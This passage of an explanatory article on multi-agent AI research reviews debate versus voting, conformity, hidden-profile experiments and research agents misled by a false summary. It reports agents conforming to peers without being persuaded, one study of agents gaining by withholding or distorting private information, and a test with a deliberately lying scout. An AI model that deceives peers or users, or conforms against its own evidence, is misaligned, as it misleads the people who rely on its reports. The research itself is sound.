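For the haulage company, one report might give 4,200 employees and the other 5,600. The cover letter should flag this, since Microsoft intends it to cover differences in size, framing and interpretation. The user can then follow the citations in both reports to find the footnote about contractors.

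The judge could miss or misdescribe the difference between the two reports. A user who reads only the cover letter therefore relies on the judge as much as a Grok user relies on the leader. But Council keeps both reports, so the user can still find what the judge missed.

Microsoft offers Council through the same early-access programme as Critique, but its March announcement gives DRACO results only for Critique. A test like DRACO would be a poor fit for Council, because Council's value depends on whether people make better decisions after reading two reports and a cover letter.

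### Whether to show the disagreement

Giving the user one answer makes sense when the system is better placed than the user to decide. People often ask a research assistant about subjects they don't know well, so they may have no good way to choose between two confident reports and may pick the one that reads better or confirms what they already thought. Reading both also takes time, and many differences aren't worth that time, since even two runs of the same model can diverge by chance. If a leader has opened the sources and found that one agent misread a table, the user gains little from seeing the mistake.

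But some disagreements depend on what the user wants. Whether a headcount should include contractors depends on what the user plans to do with it, which agents can't discover by discussing it among themselves. Showing both figures also lets the user recover if the system would have chosen badly. Duke University (2026) argues that asking several AI "perspectives" the same question can stop people from fixing on the first answer they see, but warns that the method can't force a model to give true answers and doesn't replace expertise.

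Two reports can also mislead people when they agree. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* suggests that a finding is more credible if both models reach it independently. This is true if their errors are independent. If each model gets one question in ten wrong, both will then be wrong on only one in a hundred. But if all their errors come from the same misleading web pages, both will be wrong on one in ten, and a finding they agree on will be no more credible than one from a single model.

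When users asked Grok 4 for its surname in 2025, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler", according to an xAI explanation that Willison quoted. Several agents running the same search could all have found the meme and agreed on that answer.

When models disagree, a system could check the sources first and tell the user only about what they leave unresolved, as with the headcounts in the previous section. Council doesn't go quite this far, since Microsoft describes its judge as comparing the two reports and doesn't mention it reopening their sources. Grok's leader has tools it could use to check, but xAI's guide doesn't require it to tell the user what it couldn't resolve.

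## What happens when agents debate the same information

xAI's documentation doesn't show whether Grok's agents answer better because they discuss the question first. Researchers have tested debate on simpler systems, in which all the agents get the same question and the same information. These systems usually beat a single agent. But a vote on the agents' first answers, with no discussion at all, often does as well.

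### The original debate procedure

Many later studies test the version in Du, Li and colleagues (2024), *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which had a first version in May 2023. It has four steps:

1. Several copies of one model answer the question separately and give their reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers and reasoning, with a prompt asking it to use them as advice and update its own answer.
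3. The agents repeat step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. If they still disagree at the end, the majority answer wins.

Most of the tests used three copies of GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and two rounds of debate.

| Task | One agent | Vote without debate | Debate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| School maths problems | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 67.0% | 71.1% |
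| Naming a legal chess move | 29.3% | 36.0% | 45.2% |

Debate scored highest on every task, but the vote alone gave roughly half of the improvement over a single agent. Debate's advantage over the vote is also uncertain on some tasks. On school maths, the difference was four points, and each score had a margin of error of about four points.

Unlike a vote, debate can produce an answer that no agent gave at first. Three agents asked to calculate 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26 answered 236, −214 and 210. After reading each other's working, all three gave the correct answer, 160.

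But the agents also converged without good reason. When they were unsure of a fact, such as where a computer scientist was born, they quickly settled on one version, which wasn't always right. Du and colleagues found the agents rather "agreeable" and suggested this may come from training models to follow instructions and please people.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three agents are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

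probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each agent is right 80% of the time, the vote is right 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%, of the time, although no agent has learned anything from another.

As with Council's two reports, the gain from voting shrinks if the agents make the same mistakes, which copies of one model may do because they have the same training. Suppose that half the time the three agents act as one agent, so they are all right or all wrong together. The vote is right 80% of the time in those cases and 89.6% of the time in the others, or 84.8% overall, which is half the gain that independent agents would give.

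Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the formula gives a majority vote of three agents a 35.2% chance of being right. A vote amplifies whatever the agents already lean towards, including a common misconception.

That last figure assumes that the correct answer needs two of the three votes. In a larger group, where the most popular answer wins even without a majority, 40% can be enough if the mistakes are spread over several wrong answers, but not if the agents that are wrong all give the same one. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that if independent agents favour the correct answer even slightly over each wrong one, the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

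### How much debate adds to the vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, using five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions. They tried three kinds of debate, in which the agents read everyone's answers, read only some of them, or worked through a central agent that combined them.

| Model | One agent | Best debate set-up | Vote without debate |
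| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

These are averages, and debate did better on some tasks, such as common-sense questions with the Qwen model. Longer debates generally did slightly worse than shorter ones. When three copies of GPT-4 answered four sets of questions, debate and the vote scored within about two points of each other.

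Du and colleagues had found a clear advantage for debate, and the way answers were extracted may explain part of the difference. The scoring program has to extract each agent's final answer from its text, and it can misread a correct answer. Choi and colleagues scored the Qwen model on school maths in two ways. With the original study's extraction method, debate got 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they instead told the agents to put the answer in a fixed format, debate got 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of debate's apparent benefit may therefore have come from agents writing answers that the program could read.

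### Why talking may not help on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. An agent's belief can be pictured as a bag of ten balls, eight of which carry the correct answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. Each time it reads an answer in the debate, it adds a ball with that answer to the bag.

The five agents are copies, so they all start with the same bag, and on average four of their five answers are correct. After one round, the bag holds on average 12 correct balls out of 15, which is still 80%. In one debate all five answers may be correct, and the share rises to 13 out of 15, or 87%. In another only two are, and it falls to 10 out of 15, or 67%. Over many debates, the rises and falls cancel out:

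E[pₜ | all rounds before t] = pₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the probability that an agent gives the correct answer after round t, and E means the expected value. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale.

The result holds if, for example, the agents start with identical beliefs and all read each other's answers. It also assumes that agents only count answers, and nothing in the model makes a correct answer more convincing than a wrong one. The proof therefore applies to debates that carry no information beyond the answers, and doesn't show whether agents recognise a good argument.

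Measured accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round on most tasks, as the theory predicts. But the published averages seem to start after the first exchange, which sharply lowered accuracy on arithmetic. A Qwen agent working alone was right 81% of the time, while the five agents averaged 54% after one round of debate. On formal logic, accuracy kept falling in later rounds, from 49% after the first to 40% after the fifth.

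Debate can make a group less accurate even if each agent's accuracy stays the same. If three agents that are each right 80% of the time talk until they always agree, and their individual accuracy doesn't change, the group is also right 80% of the time. A majority vote before the discussion would have been right 89.6% of the time. Individual accuracy can also rise without any gain for the group. If each agent adopts the majority's first answer, individual accuracy rises from 80% to 89.6%, but the group does no better than the original vote. Better individual answers after a debate are therefore weak evidence that the debate helped.

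Choi and colleagues then tried to steer debates towards correct answers. In one version, an agent that reached the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised the Qwen model's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%, well above the plain vote. The method can't be used in practice because someone has to know the correct answer already, but it suggests how much a reliable check could add. Two practical versions pulled agents towards the previous round's majority. They reached about 76%, better than ordinary debate, but on average didn't beat the plain vote.

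### Debate compared with a second try alone

A debate gives each agent another chance to think, which may help even if seeing the other agents' answers doesn't. A fair test of debate therefore also needs agents that reconsider their own answers alone.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested debate in teams of ten copies of one small model on hard maths and science questions. Over three rounds, agents either read their peers' reasoning or saw only their own previous answer. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as working alone, and its accuracy was equal or lower. In the worst set-up, the share of questions on which at least one agent had the correct answer was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the group got right. Reading just two peers was enough to make agents conform often, meaning that they changed their answers because others held different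 ones rather than because of the others' reasons.

The researchers cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which limited how persuasive a good argument could be. All three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they may have been poor judges of the reasoning they did see.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of reconsidering, seeing peers' answers and reading their reasons. Five copies of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, answered 4,900 exam questions. Where they disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate versions of the next round: one where it reconsidered alone, one where it saw its peers' answers, and one where it saw their answers and reasons.

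This produced 5,200 comparisons. In 37% of them, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, so counting every change as peer influence would greatly overstate that influence. The researchers then looked at the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), it switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the answers, which the researchers count as conformity. In another 487, it kept its answer after seeing only the answers but switched when it also saw the reasons.

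| Cause of the switch | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Peers' answers alone | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' reasons | 146 | 166 | 175 |

We might expect reasons to lead agents to the truth more reliably than bare answers do. In these cases they didn't, since slightly more of the agents that only reasons could move went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. These were stubborn cases, however, and reasons did help individual agents a little overall. The group gained nothing:

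| What the agents saw | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| First answers only | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Own answer again | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Compared with having agents reconsider alone, full debate corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 correct ones wrong, while using 57% more tokens. One agent answering once scored 75.1% with 700 tokens, so even the best result was about two points higher and used more than six times the tokens.

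The agents also seemed to respond more to how many peers gave an answer than to the peers' arguments. In a further test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the correct answer. The agent was right 14% of the time when one peer was right, 61% when two were and 89% when three were.

The evidence on debate is mixed. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) compares the majority answer before and after three rounds in 6,925 debates, each between three copies of one model. In 253 debates, a correct majority became wrong. Keeping every first vote would have prevented 251 of these failures but lost 804 corrections, so debate improved on the first vote by about eight percentage points.

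Some of that gain may come from how the researchers counted votes. They broke three-way ties alphabetically, so a debate that brought three disagreeing agents to agreement could count as correcting a wrong majority. They report that ties affected about 10% of the votes in the part of the data they checked.

Li and colleagues also compared debate with private revision for models in reasoning mode, which work through a problem at length before answering. Both methods started from the same first answers, but debate produced more correct final answers. This conflicts with the results for GPT-4o and the small models. Perhaps reasoning models are better at telling a sound argument from a popular answer, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

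How often a model revises its answers is a poor predictor of the result of a debate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but debate overturned 2.2% of Sonnet's correct majorities and 8.5% of Llama's.

### Giving in without being persuaded

When an agent joins the majority, it may have changed its view of the problem or only its answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside four open models to find out which had happened. Their set-up comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had actors agree on a wrong answer to see whether a volunteer would go along.

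The researchers ask questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first work out that the country is Spain. The agent first answers Madrid on its own. Three scripted peers then say Rome without giving a reason, and the agent answers again. If it switches to Rome, the researchers check whether "Spain" is still active inside the model.

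They do this with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words the model is poised to produce. They measure how often "Spain" appears among the top 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and subtract the same figure for an unrelated country. A score of 0 means the two countries appear equally often, and a score near 1 means "Spain" almost always appears and the other country almost never does.

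The researchers also repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it, because the agent might otherwise infer "Spain" from its own earlier "Madrid".

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, visible | Score, hidden |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
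| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When the first answer was hidden, all four models still represented the original country to some degree while giving the majority's answer, so they must have derived the country from the question. The finding is weaker for Llama, where the effect almost disappeared when the first answer was visible.

An agent can represent "Spain" without believing that the answer is Madrid. To test whether the fact could still affect the answer, the researchers strengthened the "Spain" signal inside agents that had given in. At the best setting, the original answer came back in 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated country instead. Strengthening the original signal had no clear effect on Gemma or Llama. So there is good evidence only for the Qwen models that agents keep a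 usable version of one answer while giving another.

A low score doesn't prove that an agent was persuaded, either. When the researchers ordered agents to give a particular answer, without trying to persuade them, three of the four models scored close to zero.

The most useful result for designers may be that three of the four models gave in more often when they could not see their first answer, although Llama gave in less. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions when its first answer was hidden, compared with 8% when it was visible. A system that summarises or trims an agent's history between rounds could therefore change how strongly that agent's agreement supports an answer.

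Peers can also be more persuasive when they state a false premise than when they give only a wrong answer. When the peers said that the Sagrada Familia was in Italy, Gemma gave in 52% of the time, about twice as often as when they only said "Rome". With the same change, the larger Qwen model's rate rose from 39% to 49%. When the peers correctly said it was in Spain but named the wrong capital, the Qwen model gave in only 6% of the time.

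These experiments used only facts that each model already knew, 3% to 9% of the full set. Reading the agents' internal states didn't offer a better way to vote either. When copies of each model debated freely, the answers they stated in the next round were at least as accurate as those the researchers inferred from their internal states.

### Sounding agreeable and changing position

Agents can also express agreement or disagreement without changing their positions at all. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions on politics and society. The groups included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. At each turn, an agent got instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

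Tone had a large effect on what the agents said. Depending on the group, they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet an agent's last answer matched its first 92% to 97% of the time. Some agents came to agree less with their own earlier arguments. After a peer pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B usually went from completely agreeing with its earlier text to mostly agreeing with it, but it kept its answer.

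These agents could see their first answers throughout, which may have made them keep those answers, as it did for three of Ni and Zou's four models. The questions also have no correct answer, so keeping an answer isn't a mistake. But an orchestrator could easily misjudge whether its agents agree if it goes by the tone of their discussion. It would do better to ask each agent separately for its answer and compare the answers.

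### When debate is more likely to help

Agents in a debate need to have something to learn from each other. In the GPT-4o study, about half of the wrong agents that stuck to their answers alone had no peer with the correct answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, argue that ordinary debate lacks varied starting views and agents that accurately report their confidence.

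Using different models is one way to get variety. When Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate Google's Bard on 20 maths problems, ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11 and the two together solved 17. That is promising, but 20 problems are too few to conclude much from. Giving copies of one model different roles may also help. In Choi and colleagues' tests on medical questions, debate between roles such as doctor and psychologist scored up to 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote. On school maths, voting still scored much higher than debate, even with such roles.

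Agents can also differ in the evidence they have. If each agent knows a fact that the others lack, a vote can't combine those facts, but a discussion might. The next section covers how well agents combine facts through discussion.

Debate is also more useful when the agents can check each other's reasons. An agent that reads "14 × 15 = 210" can redo the multiplication and accept the result even if most of the other agents gave a different answer. The martingale's assumption that agents only count answers then no longer holds. If the reason is "I recall that this scientist was born in Spain", the agent can only check it against its own memory, which may contain the same error.

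Wang, Xie and colleagues warn in *From Debate to Decision* that a system that stops as soon as its agents agree can confidently commit to wrong answers. Instead of relying on consensus, they propose calibrating the whole system's decision whether to act or hand the question on.

### Overturning the majority

Voting can also discard a correct answer. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to have models debate when they grade other models' work. Another option is to keep the vote but learn when to overrule it.

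He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, claim that the record of a debate contains enough clues to overturn the majority safely. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The agents ended with a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those, about one in four. A rule that overturned the majority in only those 175 cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

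Their rule is a small statistical model, not a language model. It uses 22 features of each debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the lone agent held its position and whether it raised anything new. GPT-4o grades the arguments to produce eight of the features.

| Rule for split votes | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
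| Always side with the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The rule helped, but less than the claim suggests. It produced a net gain of 30 correct answers across 1,754 questions, and it missed 136 of the 175 cases where a minority of agents was right. Eleven of those 30 came from school maths, where a wrong step is easy to spot. On the other five sets of questions, the gain was about 1.2 percentage points.

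Even this is probably too optimistic. The rule overturns a majority when the lone agent's estimated chance of being right passes a threshold. He and his colleagues chose a separate threshold for each set of questions, using the same predictions they then used to measure the gain. They acknowledge that this could overstate the gain on the smaller sets. With one threshold for all the questions, the gain was 1.1 points, but they also chose that threshold after seeing the results.

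If the majority was right in all 511 of the other split votes, unanimous answers were right only about 74% of the time, which is odd because that is no more often than the majority in a split vote. Either agreement between these agents is no sign that they are right, or both sides were wrong in some of the 511. If both sides were sometimes wrong, some of the "wrong" reversals did no harm, and the GPT-4o judge may have done better than its score suggests.

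The study doesn't compare debate plus the rule with the best of the three models working alone or with a vote before the debate, so it doesn't show that the combination beats either one. It does give reason not to assume that another language model will settle a disagreement well. A lead agent that reads a discussion and picks a winner has much the same job as the GPT-4o judge, which got fewer than half of its reversals right.

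### What newer models might change

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Choi and colleagues mainly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Ni and Zou's largest had 27 billion, and the detailed study of conformity relied mostly on GPT-4o. Rates also vary too much between models to apply one model's rate to another. When Hao and colleagues repeated their test of agents reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

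Stronger models could make debate more useful if they are better at recognising a sound argument, and the results for reasoning models hint at this. But debate could become less useful if copies of a strong model agree on nearly everything, because the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones they share, which neither voting nor discussion will reveal. The only study here with GPT-5.6 models used opinion questions, so its results can't show which effect is larger.

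The experiments also mostly used short questions that agents had to answer from memory or by reasoning. In current products, an agent can often respond to disagreement by opening the source or running the code, which is better than repeating its answer or giving in.

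## What happens when each agent holds different evidence

In most debate experiments, every agent reads the same facts, and a vote can do about as well as a discussion. When each agent knows something the others don't, they can all vote for the wrong answer even if each one reasons perfectly from what it knows.

### How a hidden profile works

Suppose four agents have to choose between options A and B. All four know the same three points for A, and each also knows one point for B that the others don't know. Every point carries the same weight.

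| Who is counting | Points for A | Points for B | Choice |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Any one agent | 3 | 1 | A |
| All four together | 3 | 4 | B |

An orchestrator that asked only for answers would get four votes for A and see no disagreement. The orchestrator could learn that B is better only if the agents shared their points with each other or included them in their reports.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985 to study human groups. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones, and found the right answer less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

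Private facts can be harder to recognise than in this example, because an agent may have no way of knowing that a fact it holds is decisive. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes a task in which four agents choose a place of refuge, and one option lies across a bridge. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge.

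### How often groups find the answer

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes a hidden-profile test of Claude models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. They talked, then voted, and succeeded if a majority picked the better option. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models succeeded only 17% to 36% of the time, less often than if they had tossed a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

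Li and colleagues had found a similar gap in 15 earlier models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. On HiddenBench, their set of 65 tasks, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for agents that had all the facts from the start. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%.

Anthropic reports that more intelligent models do better, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. These findings may be compatible, since Anthropic tested a single family of models and most of the improvement came from one model.

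People struggle with these tasks too. On three of them, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when the model had all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1.

### Facts that agents don't mention or don't press

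A group can fail because an agent never volunteers its private fact, or because it mentions the fact but drops it once the others seem to agree. Anthropic names both failures but doesn't report which was more common in its test.

Other experiments suggest that the first is the bigger problem. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) let agents discuss the HiddenBench tasks, then searched their messages for the private facts. Agents running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stated only 1.7% of those facts in full. The search would miss paraphrases, so the true share is probably higher, but the discussions clearly left out a lot. A separate copy of the model was right 35.9% of the time after reading only the question, 25.6% after reading a whole discussion, and 89.7% when given all the facts.

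When Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew in its first message, accuracy rose above 90%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. This doesn't rule out the second failure, because the agents shared the facts before any consensus had formed.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give evidence of the second failure. In their simulated discussions, the majority tended to prevail over experts in the minority, even when the moderator initially opposed the majority's view. They also studied a third reason for silence, which is that an agent can gain by withholding or distorting private information.

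The agent making the decision can also weigh the evidence badly. Imel and colleagues gave a deciding agent all the facts, each labelled with the agents that had stated it. When the private facts supported the right answer, removing the labels raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8% to 97.2%. The model had given extra weight to facts with more names beside them, even though those facts had more names only because the researchers had given them to every agent. But when the widely shared facts were the useful ones, removing the labels lowered the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 10.6 points.

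### Getting agents to share what they know

Asking agents to share helps only somewhat. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that they might have different information raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Changing the procedure worked better. Li and colleagues compared several set-ups on 18 tasks:

| Set-up | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| :- | :- | :- |
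| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states everything first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In "exchange, then decide", each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The gains may be smaller elsewhere, since Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55% with ordinary discussion on the full set of tasks. Having each agent state all its evidence works best, but this is practical only when that evidence is a few sentences long, and a subagent that has read dozens of files has to choose what to pass on.

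Babu and colleagues instead use a controller that decides who speaks next and what to ask them, but never answers the question itself. Before each turn, every agent gives a probability for each possible answer. If the group is confident but has heard little new evidence, the controller asks the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average to challenge the leading answer. If the discussion is repeating itself, the controller asks the agent that has spoken least to contribute a new fact.

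Across 12 models, this raised average accuracy on HiddenBench to 83%, compared with 26% when agents took turns in a fixed order. Accuracy fell most when the controller could no longer call on a quiet agent to share what it knew, which again suggests that unmentioned facts are the main problem. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the controller's scores seem to come from only 45 of the tasks (they are all multiples of 1/45), while the turn-taking scores cover all 65. But a gap of 57 points is too large for the choice of tasks to explain easily. The system also tries out every possible next step before choosing one, which must take a lot of computation.

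Lead agents in products such as Anthropic's Research have an advantage over these groups. The agents in the tests don't know that their information differs, but a lead tells each subagent what to read, so it can ask each one for whatever the others are unlikely to have seen.

### When one of the sources lies

Private facts help only if they are true. In Anthropic's companion test, a listening agent makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on reports from four scripted scouts, each covering part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision, and nobody warns the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

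The listener can still catch the liar because the reports overlap. If one scout says a route is fast and another says it is slow, at least one is wrong, but the listener can't tell which. If a third scout also says it is slow, the first is probably the liar.

Anthropic compares the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all reports, even contradictory ones. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once it has contradicted two others. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy on routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between blind trust and perfect detection, and the models ranked in the same order across four scenarios.

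The second policy works because there is only one liar. If two scouts had copied the same false report, both would contradict an honest scout, and the listener would ignore the honest one.

### Why one level of trust can't fix both problems

When one agent reports something that no other agent does, the others should take the unfamiliar fact seriously in the hidden profile, but the listener in the scout test should grow suspicious of that agent.

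The four agents from the first example show why no general level of trust handles both. Suppose an agent counts the points it knows itself in full, but gives each point it hears from a colleague a weight of w, between 0 and 1. It knows three points for A and one for B, and its colleagues tell it three more for B:

total for A = 3

total for B = 1 + 3w

B is correct, and the agent chooses it if w is greater than two-thirds. Now suppose that the agent's own point for B is real but one colleague invented the other three. The totals are the same, but A is correct. Making the agent sceptical enough to choose A here, by lowering w below two-thirds, would also make it choose A in the first case, where B is correct.

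To get both cases right, the agent has to use something besides the totals. It could notice that three colleagues supplied the points in the first case and only one did in the second, or check the points against their sources.

General scepticism can have unpredictable effects. Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to argue against the others. On three tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

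Anthropic points out that people make trust conditional. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and people who lie risk their reputations. Agents usually have no record of how reliable their peers have been. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tests agents that build such a record from earlier interactions. Accuracy dropped sharply for nearly all the models when they picked the wrong peer as the reliable one. But GPT-5-mini sometimes overrode a trusted peer whose answer was clearly wrong, so agents can rely on a record and still check their peers' answers.

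### Giving each document its own agent

Documents can also conflict when nobody is lying. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, use the question "In which year was Michael Jordan born?" and four documents:

| Document | Answer | Type of conflict |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Profile of the basketball player | 1963 | Ambiguity |
| Profile of a professor at Berkeley with the same name | 1956 | Ambiguity |
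| Altered biography of the basketball player | 1998 | Misinformation |
| Account of the player's early career | None | Noise |

A good answer gives both 1963 and 1956, explains that they belong to different people, and leaves out 1998. A majority vote can't do this because it returns only one answer.

The MADAM-RAG system gives each document to a separate agent, which answers from that document alone. An aggregator reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. The agents read this and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds or until no agent changes its answer. Because each document has its own agent, the aggregator receives an answer based on a document that mentions the professor even when several others are about the player.

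The separation helps most with ambiguity, since the agents can report which Michael Jordan they read about. Misinformation is harder to handle because the procedure doesn't make agents open another source, so the aggregator has to judge from their explanations and whatever the model already knows. In this case the documents do contain evidence that the 1998 birth year is wrong, since they date Jordan's joining the Chicago Bulls to 1984. But one of the documents with that date is the early-career document, which counts as noise. If its agent reported only "unknown", its evidence would be lost.

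Wang and colleagues compared the system with a single model that read all the documents together. They counted a response as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false ones.

| Model | Misinformation | Ambiguity | Both, plus noise |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
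| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

In each pair, the first figure is for a single model and the second is for MADAM-RAG. MADAM-RAG did better every time, but only by 2 to 6 points on the mixed questions, which most resemble a real search. It also calls the model many more times, and the comparison doesn't control for the number of tokens used.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the aggregator rather than the debate. With Llama on the misinformation questions, the aggregator added 19 points and extra rounds of debate added 5.3. The system did worse as Wang and colleagues increased the number of false documents from one to three, but it still did better than the alternatives.

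### How research agents handle a false summary

These models are old, but a single bad document can still mislead newer research agents. *DRNOISE* (2026) contains 100 questions, such as which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to the right answer, but no record states it outright. A second version of each task adds an ordinary-looking summary that states a wrong answer.

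| Model | Without the false summary | With it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The agents usually had some of the true records. GPT-5.4 found at least one on all 100 tasks. But with the false summary present, it searched an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1 and found a complete chain on only 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers put all the records into its context, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly despite the summary. So it could usually resolve the conflict, but it tended to stop searching before it had enough evidence.

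A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 in a single run of the tasks. Telling it to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised the score to 67, though that instruction largely reveals the trap. When the false claim was presented as an anonymous forum post instead of a trade review, the agent adopted the false answer on 54% of the tasks it had previously solved, down from 84%.

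These agents worked alone. In an orchestrated system, a subagent that made the same mistake would report the wrong supplier with a citation, and the lead might never learn about the records that contradicted it. A second subagent could find the same summary and appear to confirm the first one's answer.

False confirmation of this kind is common in at least one real product. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All of them had already passed a check of the final answer. The researchers ask up to six questions about each, in order:

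1. Does the main claim have a relevant citation?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources trace back to independent origins?
4. If the sources conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does it state which source holds which position?
6. Does it weigh the sources' authority, date and internal consistency?

If the sources agree, there are only five questions, and the fifth is instead whether the answer claims exactly what the sources support.

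A third of the answers (33.2%) failed the third question because several cited pages came from the same origin. In another 12.5%, the agent overlooked a conflict. Only a third passed every step, so a correct answer is weak evidence that an agent handled its sources well.

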